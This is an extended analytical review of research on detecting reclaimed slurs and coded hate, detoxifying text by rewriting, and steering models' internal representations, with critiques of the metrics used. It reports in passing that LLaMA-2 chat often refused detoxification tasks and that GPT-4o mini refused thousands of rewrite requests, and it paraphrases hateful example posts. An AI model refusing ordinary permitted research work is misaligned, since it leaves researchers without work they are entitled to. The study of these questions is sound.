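Someone who reclaims a slur uses the word rather than mentioning it, so there may be no quotation marks or condemnation to show the speaker's attitude. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked 21 people to judge 300 posts, 100 for each of three English slurs, one each against Black people, gay men and women. The researchers recruited the annotators through organisations for minorities and women in AI, and each person judged posts containing a slur against their own group.

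The annotators often disagreed. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their agreement about whether a post was derogatory ranged from 0.19 to 0.33, depending on the slur. Their agreement about what kind of reclamation a post showed, if any, ranged from 0.05 to 0.18. Some disagreements arose because an annotator lacked background knowledge. One took a post about wanting "a lemonade moment" as a reference to Beyoncé, while another thought it was nonsense. Other disagreements reflected different experiences of the slur. A trans interviewee thought that mostly cisgender gay men had reclaimed the slur for gay men, and so did not consider it a word for trans people to use.

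The annotators also said whether they would want a post reported as hate speech if its author belonged to the group, and whether they would if the author didn't. Chance and colleagues compared their answers with Perspective's score for attacks on identity. For the slur against Black people, the score differed from the share of annotators who would want the post reported by an average of 0.42 if they assumed the author was Black, but only 0.14 if they assumed the author wasn't. So the scores matched the annotators' judgements much better when the annotators assumed an outsider was speaking. For the slur against women, the difference was slightly larger when the author was assumed not to be a woman (0.22, against 0.18), perhaps because friendly uses of the slur are now so common.

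Perspective scored every post containing the slur against Black people at 0.40 or higher. One of its largest errors was on a post by someone who hated being called that slur. Another was on a joke about smoking twenty cigarettes at once, which used a British slang word for cigarettes that is also a slur for gay men. Stojnić and Lepore think a slur's offensiveness belongs to its sound and spelling, and this seems to describe Perspective's scores better than the annotators' judgments.

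Chance and Chang gave the same 300 posts to eight newer systems, four of them general language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and WildChat) and four built for moderation (OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, LlamaGuard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard). Agreement with the annotators' majority verdict ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 on a similar scale, and the moderation systems did no better as a group. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post, though its developers designed it to check requests to chatbots, not social media posts. A program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right about 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation did better, and only after the researchers added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt.

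The definitions improved four of the systems and made Llama 3 and WildChat worse. They also changed the models' explanations. Words from the definitions, such as "camaraderie" and "low opinion", replaced more specific remarks about how people use each slur. Chance and Chang conclude that definitions in a prompt can't supply the judgement the task requires.

The annotators judged reclamation assuming that the author belonged to the group. The longer prompt included the same assumption, but the shorter one didn't. The improvement might therefore be due to this extra information and not to the definitions, and the models may have done poorly with the shorter prompt partly because they were given a different question from the annotators. The annotators also agreed so little with each other that we shouldn't expect the models to match their majority verdict closely.

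### Word, author or policy

A classifier might flag a reclaimed slur because it reacts to the word, because the text doesn't reveal who wrote it, or because its policy forbids the word. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* tests the effect of the word most directly. The researchers took 109 posts by non-binary Twitter users and replaced the slur in each with others, without changing the rest of the sentence. Six transgender and non-binary annotators then judged how harmful each version would be if the author belonged to the targeted group, and if the author did not. The choice of slur explained at most 5% of the variation in their judgements. It explained at least 19% of the variation in harm scores from three language models that had no information about the author. The percentage fell as the researchers gave the models worked examples and more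 information about the author.

This result also bears on theories that a slur offends because of its form or because it is taboo. If only form mattered, changing the slur should have changed the annotators' judgements far more than changing the sentence around it. Defenders of those theories can reply that the annotators were judging harm rather than the offensiveness of the word itself, though most filters are meant to prevent harm.

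Missing information about the author explains some of the errors. GPT-3.5's F1 score, which is high only when a system finds most harmful posts and raises few false alarms, rose from 0.72 to 0.81 when the prompt said that someone outside the targeted group had written the post. But the models made little use of the information when the prompt said that the author belonged to the targeted group. No model scored above 0.39 on those posts, and worked examples with explanations raised the best score to 0.53.

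Real platforms rarely have a record of whether a user belongs to the group a slur targets, though they may have the user's profile. *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 19 teams built systems to detect reclaimed LGBTQ+ slurs in Italian, Spanish and English. Some entries in Italian and Spanish also used the posters' short biographies. More than half of those that could be compared did worse with the biographies, and the largest gain in F1 was about 0.03. This is weak evidence that identity doesn't matter, because many biographies contained only phrases like "Music lover" or the name of a city.

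One of the teams, Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026, *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*), trained a separate model to estimate from the post and biography whether an author seemed to belong to or support the LGBTQ+ community. Their system did not perform significantly better than an ordinary classifier. Tedeschini and Fasulo acknowledge that such profiling threatens privacy and encourages stereotypes, and Chance and colleagues reject it as a form of surveillance. A tool that guesses people's sexuality to protect their speech could also be used against them.

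The Italian systems did best, with F1 scores of about 0.9, but individual words were often enough to predict the label. In the Italian test posts, one respelled slur for gay men was reclaimed every time, while "trans" was reclaimed in only 5 posts out of 456. A system could therefore do well by learning which words people reclaim, without learning to recognise reclamation. The annotators also agreed much more in Italian (0.60) than in Spanish (0.30) or English (0.16), so the Italian posts may have been clearer.

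ShieldGemma may have flagged reclaimed slurs because its policy names racial slurs among the things it prohibits. When Chance and Chang added a sentence saying that reclaimed language was not a violation, the average probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones. The drop was about twice as large for reclaimed posts, so the sentence seems to have helped the system tell the two apart a little, although Chance and Chang treat the drop as uniform and say it didn't help. LlamaGuard often flagged reclaimed slurs as hate even though its policy forbids only content that demeans or dehumanises people, which reclaimed slurs normally don't do, so better wording can't be the whole solution if a system doesn't apply its existing policy.

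### Contempt without an offensive word

Classifiers that react to offensive words also miss contempt expressed without them. ToxiGen, a 2022 collection of machine-written statements that demean particular groups without open abuse, was designed to test this. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* reports that standard classifiers did worse on these statements than on explicit hate. Later language models still had trouble. GPT-4o, for example, often misread hateful metaphors.

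*Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (2026) argues that researchers have made the problem harder by treating all implicit hate alike. It separates "shallow" cases, which ordinary classifiers can handle because the hidden meaning has become public knowledge, from "targeted" and "context-dependent" ones. The history of "Monday" as a slur in Boston fits this distinction. No classifier could have learned the code from public ratings while only insiders knew it. After newspapers reported it, a classifier could learn that the word was sometimes a slur, but would still need the rest of the conversation to tell when.

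People who want to avoid moderation can also keep inventing codes. In *Beyond Surface Forms*, Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) try to detect new codes by describing how people make them instead of listing the codes themselves. They annotated 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky and gave three language models a classification of the ways writers disguise meaning. All three models were better at finding posts with coded language, and at marking the coded words within them, when given this classification than when given four existing ones or none.

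Recent general models are still uneven at recognising coded language. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) tested several of them on Chinese online reviews, in which customers disguise their complaints. Gemini 2.5 Flash found the most coded reviews but raised more false alarms, a small Qwen model raised the fewest false alarms, and DeepSeek-V3.2 had the best balance. None of the reviews was hate speech, so the results show only how well the models recognise disguised complaints.

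Detecting a disguised word doesn't show whether the message is contemptuous. Chance and colleagues note that members of marginalised groups also respell words or insert asterisks, because filters would otherwise remove their posts. A filter that treated every disguised word as a sign of hate would wrongly flag posts by people who were working around an earlier filter's mistakes.

### The case for caution

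A platform could accept all these findings and still decide to block slurs wherever they appear. Quoted slurs can hurt readers, as prohibitionists and Stojnić and Lepore emphasise, and they may not care that the author disapproved of the slur. Gligorić and colleagues grant that people dispute whether even mentioning certain slurs is acceptable, especially when a milder expression is available. They add that some people could spread hateful material or harass opponents under the guise of counterspeech.

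The annotators who judged the 109 altered posts provide some support for caution. They considered 15.5% of the posts harmful if the author belonged to the targeted group and 82.4% if not. If a platform can't identify authors, and a proportion *p* of them are insiders, the expected share of harmful posts is 0.155*p* + 0.824(1 − *p*), which is more than half when *p* is below about 0.48. Real outsiders' posts would probably be worse, since non-binary people originally wrote all of these.

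However, part of the contrast came from the annotators' instructions, which defined harm so that most of the conditions, including pejorative use of a slur, applied only to outsiders. The calculation also treats every mistake as equally bad, although wrongly removed posts come disproportionately from the people the filter is meant to protect. And it assumes the platform can judge a post only by the slur. GPT-4's results with better prompts suggest that a system can spare most condemnations and still catch almost as much hate, at least where the text shows what the author thinks.

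The right amount of caution also depends on what the filter does. A chatbot that refuses to print a slur can still explain the word's history, so the user loses little. If a platform deletes someone's post about being called a slur, though, it silences the person who was abused.

### Scores and changing norms

Raters judge words by the standards of their own time, and a classifier keeps applying those standards until someone retrains it. Chien and colleagues worry that toxicity scores could therefore "value-lock" cultural norms and obstruct reclamation. "Queer" was once plainly a slur and is now the name of an academic field, but a filter that still scored it as a slur might block a chatbot's answer to "What is queer theory?" If filters remove friendly uses of a word, later training data could also contain mostly hostile ones, and the next classifier would be even more likely to treat the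 word as abuse.

Chien and colleagues propose letting users adjust the filter. In their pilot study, a chatbot showed answers scoring below 0.35 and always blocked those above 0.7. For answers in between, it told users which words had caused the problem and let them decide whether to read the answer and whether to allow those words in future. Thirty volunteers from Google DeepMind took part, and the researchers analysed data from 27. The volunteers chose to read the answer every time they could, and in 68% of cases they allowed similar answers in future. They rated this chatbot 66.8 out of 100 for usability, against 58.9 for one with a fixed filter. However, they found it difficult to change what the chatbot produced.

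The volunteers came from groups interested in responsible AI, and the researchers asked no demographic questions, so the study can't show whether the system helps people who reclaim slurs. It is also strange to let users control the range between the two thresholds. The score is a probability, so answers in that range are the ones whose classification is least certain, and they aren't necessarily mildly offensive. A user who agrees to see them may find a harmless discussion of queer theory or a cruel remark in polite language.

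## Rewriting offensive text

A filter that blocks "What the hell is this about?" also blocks the question. A rewriting system would keep the question by changing the sentence to "What is this about?" If developers could rewrite every toxic sentence this way without changing its content, offence would be separable from meaning in the strongest sense.

### Data, model and score

In 2022 Varvara Logacheva and colleagues published ParaDetox, the first large collection of toxic sentences paired with milder versions. It contains about 11,000 English pairs. Crowdworkers wrote the milder versions and checked that they kept the original meaning and were no longer toxic. The researchers then trained BART, a model that converts one text into another, to rewrite the toxic sentences as the milder ones.

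Researchers usually evaluate such a system with three numbers between 0 and 1. Style accuracy is the share of its rewrites that a toxicity classifier accepts as non-toxic. Similarity measures how close the rewrites are in content to the originals. Fluency is the share that another classifier accepts as grammatical. The joint score multiplies them:

J = style accuracy × similarity × fluency

Suppose the original is "The damn council has closed the library again." A bland system writes "Some people are unhappy with the council." A faithful system writes "The council has closed the library again", but it more often leaves a swear word in. Over a whole test set, they might score as follows:

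- Bland: 0.95 × 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.51
- Faithful: 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.57

The faithful system wins, although 30% of its rewrites are still toxic, against 5% for the bland one.

This example is invented, but Khondaker, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan (2024), in *A Framework for Detoxification with Explanations*, found a very similar case when they trained Meta's language model LLaMA-2 in two ways. Training on ParaDetox gave a style accuracy of 0.73, a similarity of 0.85 and a J of 0.60. Training on pairs that ChatGPT had written, with an instruction to explain the toxicity before rewriting, gave 0.96, 0.58 and 0.55. They preferred the second version despite its lower J, because they think removing toxicity matters more than avoiding a few alterations. That is a value judgement, and anyone who ranks systems by J makes a different one, that losing a third of the similarity is as bad as losing a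 third of the accuracy.

Developers make the same choice when they train a system on such scores. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Text Detoxification*, reward a model for each rewrite with λ × (probability that it is non-toxic) + similarity. If λ is 1, the bland system in the example would score 0.95 + 0.60 = 1.55 and the faithful one 0.70 + 0.90 = 1.60. If λ is 2, the bland system would score higher, by 2.50 to 2.30. The bland system scores higher whenever λ is above 1.2, so developers decide which kind of rewriting the model learns when they set λ.

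### What the similarity score misses

To calculate similarity, a program converts each sentence into a vector and takes the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, *a*·*b*/(|*a*||*b*|), which is 1 when they point the same way. Sentences about the same subject that share many words usually score highly, so the score works well for detecting a system that changes the subject. For example, when Khondaker and colleagues asked the chat version of LLaMA-2 to rewrite toxic text, it often refused. Its apologies were polite and grammatical, with a style accuracy of 0.98 and a fluency of 0.99, but a similarity of 0.20 reduced J to 0.20.

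A small change that reverses a sentence's meaning is much harder to catch. *Detoxification for LLM* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes a crude complaint about how much foreigners annoy the writer, which its system rewrote as "Foreigners just don't bother me, please move on." The system is designed to choose among several candidates partly by their similarity to the original, but this one kept the subject and reversed the writer's attitude.

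The score also penalises good rewriting. In tests by Yu and colleagues, the classifier rated 96% of the human rewrites in ParaDetox as non-toxic, against 90% for the BART model trained on ParaDetox. Yet the human rewrites had a lower J, 0.65 against 0.68, because their similarity was 0.77 and the model's was 0.86. An unchanged copy has a similarity of 1, so editing tends to lower similarity, even if the editor removes only the insult. If contempt is part of what a sentence means, removing it must change the meaning, but the score doesn't separate that change from one caused by careless editing.

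One proposed remedy is to hide the words that carry the style before comparing the sentences. This works for "damn", which the evaluator can hide without hiding any facts. But if the evaluator hides "Boche" in "Lessing was Boche" and "German" in the rewrite, the comparison no longer covers his nationality, and a system that wrote "Lessing was Norwegian" would score just as well.

Yu and colleagues define the task as rewriting offensive text while preserving its "original stance and intent". This is possible for "What the hell is this about?", since its author mainly wants to know something. But anyone who sets the same task for "Lessing was Boche" assumes that contempt for Germans isn't part of the speaker's stance. If it is, a rewrite can't preserve the stance without remaining derogatory.

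### Which sentences people could rewrite

ParaDetox was in English. *Multilingual and Explainable Text Detoxification with Parallel Corpora* (Dementieva, Babakov and colleagues, 2024) combines new rewrites by native speakers of German, Hindi, Amharic, Arabic and Chinese with earlier collections to cover nine languages. TextDetox, a competition for rewriting systems, used these data in 2024 and expanded to 15 languages in 2025.

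Dementieva and colleagues set out to cover only vulgar or profane wording, and excluded deep insults and hatred towards individuals or groups. Offensiveness is easiest to separate from meaning in such wording, because words like "damn" often show a feeling without describing anything. In one example, a German writer's "crappy year" became a "bad year". Even so, the editors couldn't always just delete a word. According to GPT-4's classification of the edits, they deleted 60% of the toxic phrases in Spanish but only 14% in Chinese, where they rephrased 84%. In an Amharic example, a speaker calls someone "trash", and in the rewrite the speaker tells him that he is not a good person. The rewrite replaces an insult with an assessment, as one would expect if insults resist paraphrase.

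The annotators rewrote only some of the sentences they received:

| Language | Toxic sentences collected | Sentences rewritten | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 3,521 | 1,103 | 31% |
| Amharic | 2,995 | 1,000 | 33% |
| Hindi | 2,328 | 1,007 | 43% |
| Arabic | 2,100 | 1,181 | 56% |
| Chinese | 1,380 | 1,000 | 72% |

Dementieva and colleagues report that only 1,103 of the toxic German sentences "were possible to detoxify". The remaining 69% may overstate how much toxic German can't be detoxified. The sentences came from collections of offensive and hateful comments, mostly about politics, and the project excluded hate, so annotators may have rejected many of them as outside its scope. One of the most frequent toxic words in the German data is "Lügenpresse", or "lying press", and an editor can't remove the accusation from that word without removing what the writer meant.

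The Chinese figure is even harder to interpret. Annotators sorted the sentences into neutral ones, toxic ones they could rewrite and toxic ones they couldn't, but Dementieva and colleagues don't report how many of the remaining 380 were neutral. The project used exactly 1,000 pairs per language, so the annotators may also have stopped when they had enough. The researchers had also chosen sentences beforehand that looked suitable for rewriting, in which toxic words made up less than half of the text. The high share therefore isn't evidence that toxic Chinese is easier to detoxify than toxic German.

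Automatic systems did much worse than people on these data. Dementieva and colleagues replaced fluency in J with a measure of overlap with the human rewrite. Averaged over the nine languages, the human rewrites scored 0.61, GPT-4 with tailored examples scored 0.33, and a program that deleted every word on a list of vulgar terms scored 0.30. The deletion program beat every other system in Chinese, Arabic and Amharic. GPT-4 is an old model now, but the success of such a crude method suggests that much of the offence in these sentences comes from a few removable words.

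The scores are less reliable than they look. Copying the German sentences unchanged scored 0.29. A copy has a similarity of 1 and an overlap with the human rewrite of at most 1, so the classifier must have given the toxic originals an average style accuracy of at least 0.29. Toxicity classifiers in general are known to make such errors, which here raise the score of a system that changes nothing.

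### When no rewrite keeps the meaning

Khondaker and colleagues call a text non-detoxifiable if removing its toxicity would change its meaning. Logacheva and colleagues had left such texts out of ParaDetox's pairs, but Khondaker and colleagues' system, DetoxLLM, rewrites them. One model explains why the text is toxic and writes a non-toxic version. A second model compares the two texts, and if it classifies them as different in meaning, the system shows a warning beside the rewrite.

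The detector learned from pairs of sentences that ChatGPT had labelled as having the same meaning or not. Whether it should give a warning when "Lessing was Boche" is rewritten as "Lessing was German" therefore depends on what ChatGPT treated as part of a sentence's meaning. The yes-or-no labels also don't show whether a rewrite changed the facts or only the attitude expressed.

Khondaker and colleagues tested the detector on two kinds of sentence pairs. It should accept pairs from ParaDetox, in which a person had rewritten the offensive sentence, and reject pairs in which DetoxLLM had tried to rewrite a sentence that ParaDetox's annotators had found impossible to detoxify. It was right 82.7% of the time, against 79.3% for a similar model trained on ordinary paraphrases. But only the pairs it should have accepted had human rewrites, and people writing for ParaDetox often changed only a word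 or two, so the detector could have done well by relying on how much of the wording had changed.

Four English speakers also rated the systems' output for 200 texts. For detoxifiable texts, they gave one of the two highest grades to 67.5% of DetoxLLM's rewrites and 40.6% of the ParaDetox model's. DetoxLLM's similarity score was much lower, so either the score overstates how much meaning its rewrites lose or the raters cared more about removing the toxicity than keeping the meaning. For non-detoxifiable texts, DetoxLLM produced 55% less toxic output than the ParaDetox model, but the raters judged only whether the output was toxic, not whether it kept the meaning.

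A warning makes sense if the system is advising someone about to post a comment, because the writer knows what he meant and can reject the suggestion. Dementieva and colleagues likewise recommend that platforms suggest rewrites rather than impose them.

### Rewriting hate speech

Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *LLM in the Loop*, tried to rewrite the kind of text that Dementieva and colleagues had excluded. They first repeated the ParaDetox project using GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, instead of crowdworkers. A BART model trained on GPT-4o mini's rewrites scored higher on fluency than one trained on the human rewrites (0.91 against 0.71) but lower on similarity (0.70 against 0.85). Yuan and colleagues concluded that the two sets of training data were about equally good. Multiplying their average scores even gives the model trained on GPT-4o mini's rewrites a higher J (0.62 against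 0.58), because its gain in fluency outweighs its loss of content.

They then gave GPT-4o mini 11,905 English posts from four collections of hate speech. It refused to rewrite 4,103 of them. A longer prompt produced rewrites for 474 of those, bringing the new dataset, ParaDeHate, to 8,276 pairs. The longer prompt asked for "respectful, clear, and empathetic communication" that preserved the speaker's core intent, which is impossible if that intent was to demean someone.

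GPT-4o mini was also supposed to check every rewrite for meaning and toxicity, so that the researchers could discard the failures. But 11,905 − 4,103 + 474 is exactly 8,276, so the checks seem to have removed nothing. A model that approves all of its own rewrites provides little evidence that they are faithful, and the examples that Yuan and colleagues print are not reassuring:

| Original post | Rewrite | What changed |
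|---|---|---|
| The writer uses a slur for gay men against people who keep certain secrets on Twitter | "you're not being open" | An insult became a different accusation |
| The writer jokes that Donald Trump, after calling the politician Maxine Waters unintelligent, forgot to add some racist and sexist abuse | Trump "did not include additional negative descriptors" | The writer's own abuse became a report about Trump |
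| The writer wants somebody to choke a man who keeps shouting at a golf tournament | "Somebody please stop the person" | A call for violence became a request for quiet |
| The writer hates it when people agree with everything | The writer finds it "frustrating" and wishes they would share their opinions | Little, but the original wasn't hate speech |

The joke about Waters loses the most in rewriting. The original's "He forgot to add" suggests that Trump ought to have added the abuse, so the writer endorses it. The rewrite's "did not include" removes that endorsement, and a reader might even take the sentence as mild credit to Trump. Yet the rewrite keeps the remark about her intelligence. In the golf example, most people would be glad to lose the call for violence, but it was part of what the writer wanted, so removing it changes the content.

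Deleting words helps less with hate speech than with swearing. The classifier that Yuan and colleagues used classified 69% of the original posts as toxic. Using a program to delete the toxic words roughly halved that share, to 35%, though some of the remaining toxicity may be due to words the program missed. GPT-4o mini reduced the share to 2%, but its versions were less similar to the originals, scoring 0.74 compared with 0.96 for deletion.

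### Style and content

Researchers usually treat detoxification as a form of style transfer, like making a sentence more formal or more Shakespearean. Troiano, Velutharambath and Klinger (2021), in *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text*, explain the field's reasoning that if style and content are separate, one can change the style and keep the content. They complain that researchers have applied this idea to one feature of text after another without asking which features are really styles. For example, researchers often treat positive or negative sentiment as a style. But changing "my son enjoyed the delicious pizza" to "my son hated the delicious pizza" changes whether the son liked the pizza, which is part of the sentence's content.

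Troiano and colleagues class offensiveness with formality and politeness, as a style that isn't directed at any particular object, though they allow that some styles in this group could also count as directed. The classification suits casual swearing but not slurs, because contempt for Germans and contempt for the English have different objects, and which people a speaker despises looks like content. "Boche" carries style and content together, which "damn" usually doesn't. Schoch, Du and Ji (2021) observe in *Contextualizing Variation in Text Style Transfer Datasets* that some styles may have more words of this kind, which would make the content harder to keep.

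Some researchers reply that useful rewriting doesn't require a clean separation. Troiano and colleagues cite Guillaume Lample and colleagues, who argued in 2019 that separating style from content inside a model is difficult and unnecessary. Earlier systems tried to remove the style from a sentence's vector and then add a new style. Lample and colleagues skipped the first step and trained their model to produce a sentence with the desired attribute directly. People seem to rewrite this way too, since a diplomat can soften a threat without first composing a version that has no style.

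This is a good reply to the worry about how to build a system, but not to the worry about how to evaluate one. An evaluator who checks whether a rewrite has "the same content" still has to decide what counts as content, so the similarity score still depends on the separation that the engineers avoided. Shrimai Prabhumoye and colleagues asked only that a rewrite preserve the purpose of the original, such as thanking a politician. That would allow much freer rewriting of most rude messages, but it doesn't help when the purpose is to humiliate someone.

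A platform could also drop the requirement to preserve meaning and ask for any civil sentence the writer is willing to post instead. Such a tool might be very useful, but its success wouldn't show that offence can be separated from meaning, because the writer may have agreed to say something else.

### Rewriting the training data

Shao and colleagues' method, HSPD (Hierarchical Semantic-Preserving Detoxification), rewrites each toxic text in a collection into a milder version, and developers then train a model on the milder versions. HSPD uses an ordinary language model, instructed to rewrite the text, and a small "toxic" model that Shao and colleagues trained on hate speech.

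At each step both models give every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, from which they calculate its probability. HSPD measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, δ, and converts this to a strength between 0 and 1:

α = ln(1 + δ) / (1 + ln(1 + δ))

It then selects the tokens that the toxic model makes most likely relative to the ordinary one, and lowers each one's logit in the ordinary model by α times the size of its logit in the toxic model. Suppose δ is 0.5, so α is about 0.29. The ordinary model gives "Boche" a logit of 8 and "German" a logit of 7, which makes "Boche" 2.7 times as likely. If the toxic model gives "Boche" a logit of 10, HSPD lowers its logit in the ordinary model to 8 − 2.9 = 5.1. "German" is now nearly seven times as likely as "Boche". The system writes 18 versions of each text this way and keeps the one with the best combination of low toxicity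 and high similarity.

Shao and colleagues then trained several existing models further on the rewritten texts. In the table, toxicity is the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations scored above 0.5 on a toxicity classifier. Perplexity measures how poorly another language model predicts the output, and is lower for more fluent text. Variety is the number of different two-word sequences relative to the output's length. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

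| Model | Toxicity | Perplexity | Variety | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.54 → 0.18 | 17.5 → 21.5 | 0.43 → 0.22 | 31.8% → 30.8% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.59 → 0.16 | 7.5 → 18.4 | 0.41 → 0.21 | 40.9% → 38.6% |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.79 → 0.16 | 16.7 → 22.9 | 0.42 → 0.25 | 34.1% → 32.8% |
| Falcon-7B | 0.59 → 0.13 | 10.7 → 25.0 | 0.43 → 0.21 | 39.3% → 35.1% |

The fall in toxicity is large. The best earlier methods that Shao and colleagues tested reduced GPT2-XL's toxicity only to 0.42. But the models' output also became much less varied and, as measured by perplexity, less fluent. Shao and colleagues call the effect on downstream performance negligible, but this understates it. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing earns 25%. Falcon-7B's score fell from 14.3 points above guessing to 10.1, a loss of more than a quarter of its margin.

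It is hard to tell how much of this loss comes from removing toxicity. Shao and colleagues trained each model on only 640 short rewritten texts, all from a collection of hate speech, and further training on such a small, narrow set might make any model more monotonous. A comparison with models trained on the original 640 texts would help to settle this. The elaborate adjustment of logits also doesn't always help. With LLaMA2-7B, an older and simpler way of contrasting the two models produced slightly lower toxicity, better fluency and a higher MMLU score. Nobody has pretrained a model from scratch on a corpus rewritten by HSPD, so its drawbacks at that scale are unknown.

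A further problem is that no writer is there to reject a bad rewrite. In one of Shao and colleagues' examples, a writer uses a slur to claim that Jews are in charge. HSPD rewrites this as "the Jews have taken control", which removes the slur but keeps the conspiracy theory in wording that a filter is less likely to catch. In another example, it turns a threat to stab a Muslim family into a wish to "intervene harshly" and omits the family's religion. Training data rewritten this way would contain fewer slurs and threats, but it would still contain the claim that Jews are in control, and it would no longer show that somebody had threatened Muslims.

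## Steering a model's internal representations

Steering changes the vectors from which a model computes its next word, whereas a rewriting system has to find new words for an offensive sentence. If the contempt a slur expresses and the nationality it refers to have separate directions inside the model, a developer might be able to remove the contempt before the model produces any words.

### From two sets of texts to a direction

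A toxicity direction is usually the average vector for toxic texts minus the average for non-toxic ones. In a model whose vectors have only two numbers, if the toxic texts average (5, 2) and the non-toxic texts average (1, 2), the difference is (4, 0). Dividing that by its length, 4, gives the toxicity direction *v* = (1, 0).

The developer can then subtract a fixed multiple of *v* from every vector or project *v* out. Subtracting 4*v* moves toxic and non-toxic vectors equally far. It turns a typical toxic vector, (5, 2), into a typical non-toxic one, (1, 2), but it also turns (1, 2) into (−3, 2), which is unlike anything in either set. Projecting *v* out removes only each vector's component along *v*. It replaces each vector *h* with *h* − (*h*·*v*)*v*, which turns both (5, 2) and (1, 2) into (0, 2).

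Averaging cancels whatever the two sets have in common, but any difference besides toxicity also becomes part of the direction. Developers can reduce this problem by using matched pairs. *CausalDetox* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) pairs toxic sentences with milder versions of the same sentences. But the rewriting can introduce other differences. If the milder versions tend to leave out a victim's religion, as one of HSPD's rewrites did, the "toxicity" direction will partly be a direction for mentioning religion.

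### Entanglement

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, define the entanglement of a feature *i* as its largest overlap with any other feature:

E*ᵢ* = max |*vᵢ*·*vⱼ*|, over all features *j* other than *i*

All the directions have length 1, so each product is the cosine of the angle between two of them. Li and colleagues take the absolute value because opposite directions are also entangled. For example, steering a model away from rudeness also steers it towards politeness.

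Suppose toxicity has an entanglement of 0.43 and overlaps most with the feature "about Germans". Pushing a vector by 8 along the toxicity direction changes its strength along the "about Germans" direction by 8 × 0.43, or about 3.4. Projecting toxicity out has a smaller effect. A vector of length 1 along the "about Germans" direction keeps √(1 − 0.43²), or about 90%, of its length. With an entanglement of 0.8, the push would change the vector's strength along that direction by 6.4, and projection would leave 60% of its length.

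Some entanglement is unavoidable when a model has more features than its vectors have dimensions. If *N* directions share a space of *M* dimensions, at least two of them must have an absolute cosine of √((*N* − *M*)/((*N* − 1)*M*)) or more. For 12 features in 4 dimensions, this minimum is 0.43. In 1,024 dimensions, it never exceeds about 0.03, however many features there are, so it gives no reason to expect heavy entanglement in a model of ordinary size. If contempt and nationality do overlap heavily, the more likely cause is the model's training data.

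### Training on more toxic text

Li and colleagues first tested the effect of training data on very small models, whose vectors had only four numbers. They generated 12 different sequences from three repeating patterns of the same four symbols and treated each sequence as a feature. They then varied how often one pattern appeared in the data, training ten models on each mixture. When the pattern was rare, its features were more entangled than the others. As it became more common, their entanglement fell to about 0.8, the average for the rest. This is still far above the minimum of 0.43, so training didn't spread the features' directions out as evenly as it could have.

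Toxicity might be like the rare pattern when a model is trained on carefully filtered text. To test this, Li and colleagues trained versions of Olmo-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, on C4, a filtered collection of web pages. They added varying amounts of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, up to 25% of the data. They kept the amount of clean text the same and trained two models on each mixture.

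Training on 4chan posts did little harm to the models' general abilities. Among models trained on the same total amount of text, MMLU scores rose from 31.2% with no 4chan data to 32.8% with 20%, then fell to 31.4% with 25%. Even the best score was only about eight points above guessing, so all of these models had little of the knowledge that MMLU tests.

To find out how well the models represented toxicity, the researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal vectors as input, for each attention head. Attention heads are components that bring information from earlier tokens into the current vector. Each probe predicted which of 8,960 ToxiGen statements people had labelled toxic. On average, the probes were about one percentage point more accurate in the model trained with 25% 4chan data than in the one trained on clean data. The difference was clearest among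 the heads with the most accurate probes, which matters because the steering method, inference-time intervention, changes only the top 30 of these heads.

The table compares models trained on clean data with models whose training data was 10% 4chan. The toxicity figures are Perspective scores, from 0 to 100, for continuations of ToxiGen statements and of prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of unfinished sentences that tend to elicit toxic endings. Loss measures how poorly the model predicts ordinary web text.

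| Steering | Clean: ToxiGen | Clean: RealToxicityPrompts | Clean: loss | 10% 4chan: ToxiGen | 10% 4chan: RealToxicityPrompts | 10% 4chan: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Weak (4) | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Medium (8) | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Strong (12) | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the models trained on 4chan data were more toxic than the clean models, but they were less toxic at every steering strength. On ToxiGen, even weak steering of the 4chan models gave a lower score than strong steering of the clean ones, with a much smaller increase in loss. The advantage is less impressive on RealToxicityPrompts, where the 4chan models reached a toxicity of about 14 at a loss of 2.85, and the clean models reached 13.3 at a loss of 2.88.

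Li and colleagues attribute the advantage to the 4chan posts, which they say made toxicity less entangled with other features. One would then expect a push of a given strength to do less damage, but strong steering increased the loss by 0.61 in the 4chan models and by only 0.28 in the clean ones. Perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss, rose from 13.7 to 25.3 in the 4chan models and from 13.5 to 17.8 in the clean ones. The strengths may not be comparable, however. Inference-time intervention, as Wang and colleagues describe it, multiplies each push by how much the head's activations vary along the toxicity direction, and the activations may vary more in a model trained on 4chan posts.

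The evidence that entanglement fell in Olmo-1B is also indirect. Li and colleagues used their entanglement measure on the very small models, but relied mainly on probes for Olmo-1B. An accurate probe shows that toxic and non-toxic texts differ along some direction, but that direction may still overlap with many others. They also listed the 50 tokens closest to the toxicity direction in each model. About 6 were toxic for the clean model and about 11 for the model trained on 4chan, including "stupid" and "worst". But the 4chan model's list also contains "Jew" and "Jews", and the clean model's contains "Gay". These are ordinary names for groups that people often abuse. Steering away from such a direction could make a model less likely to mention Jews.

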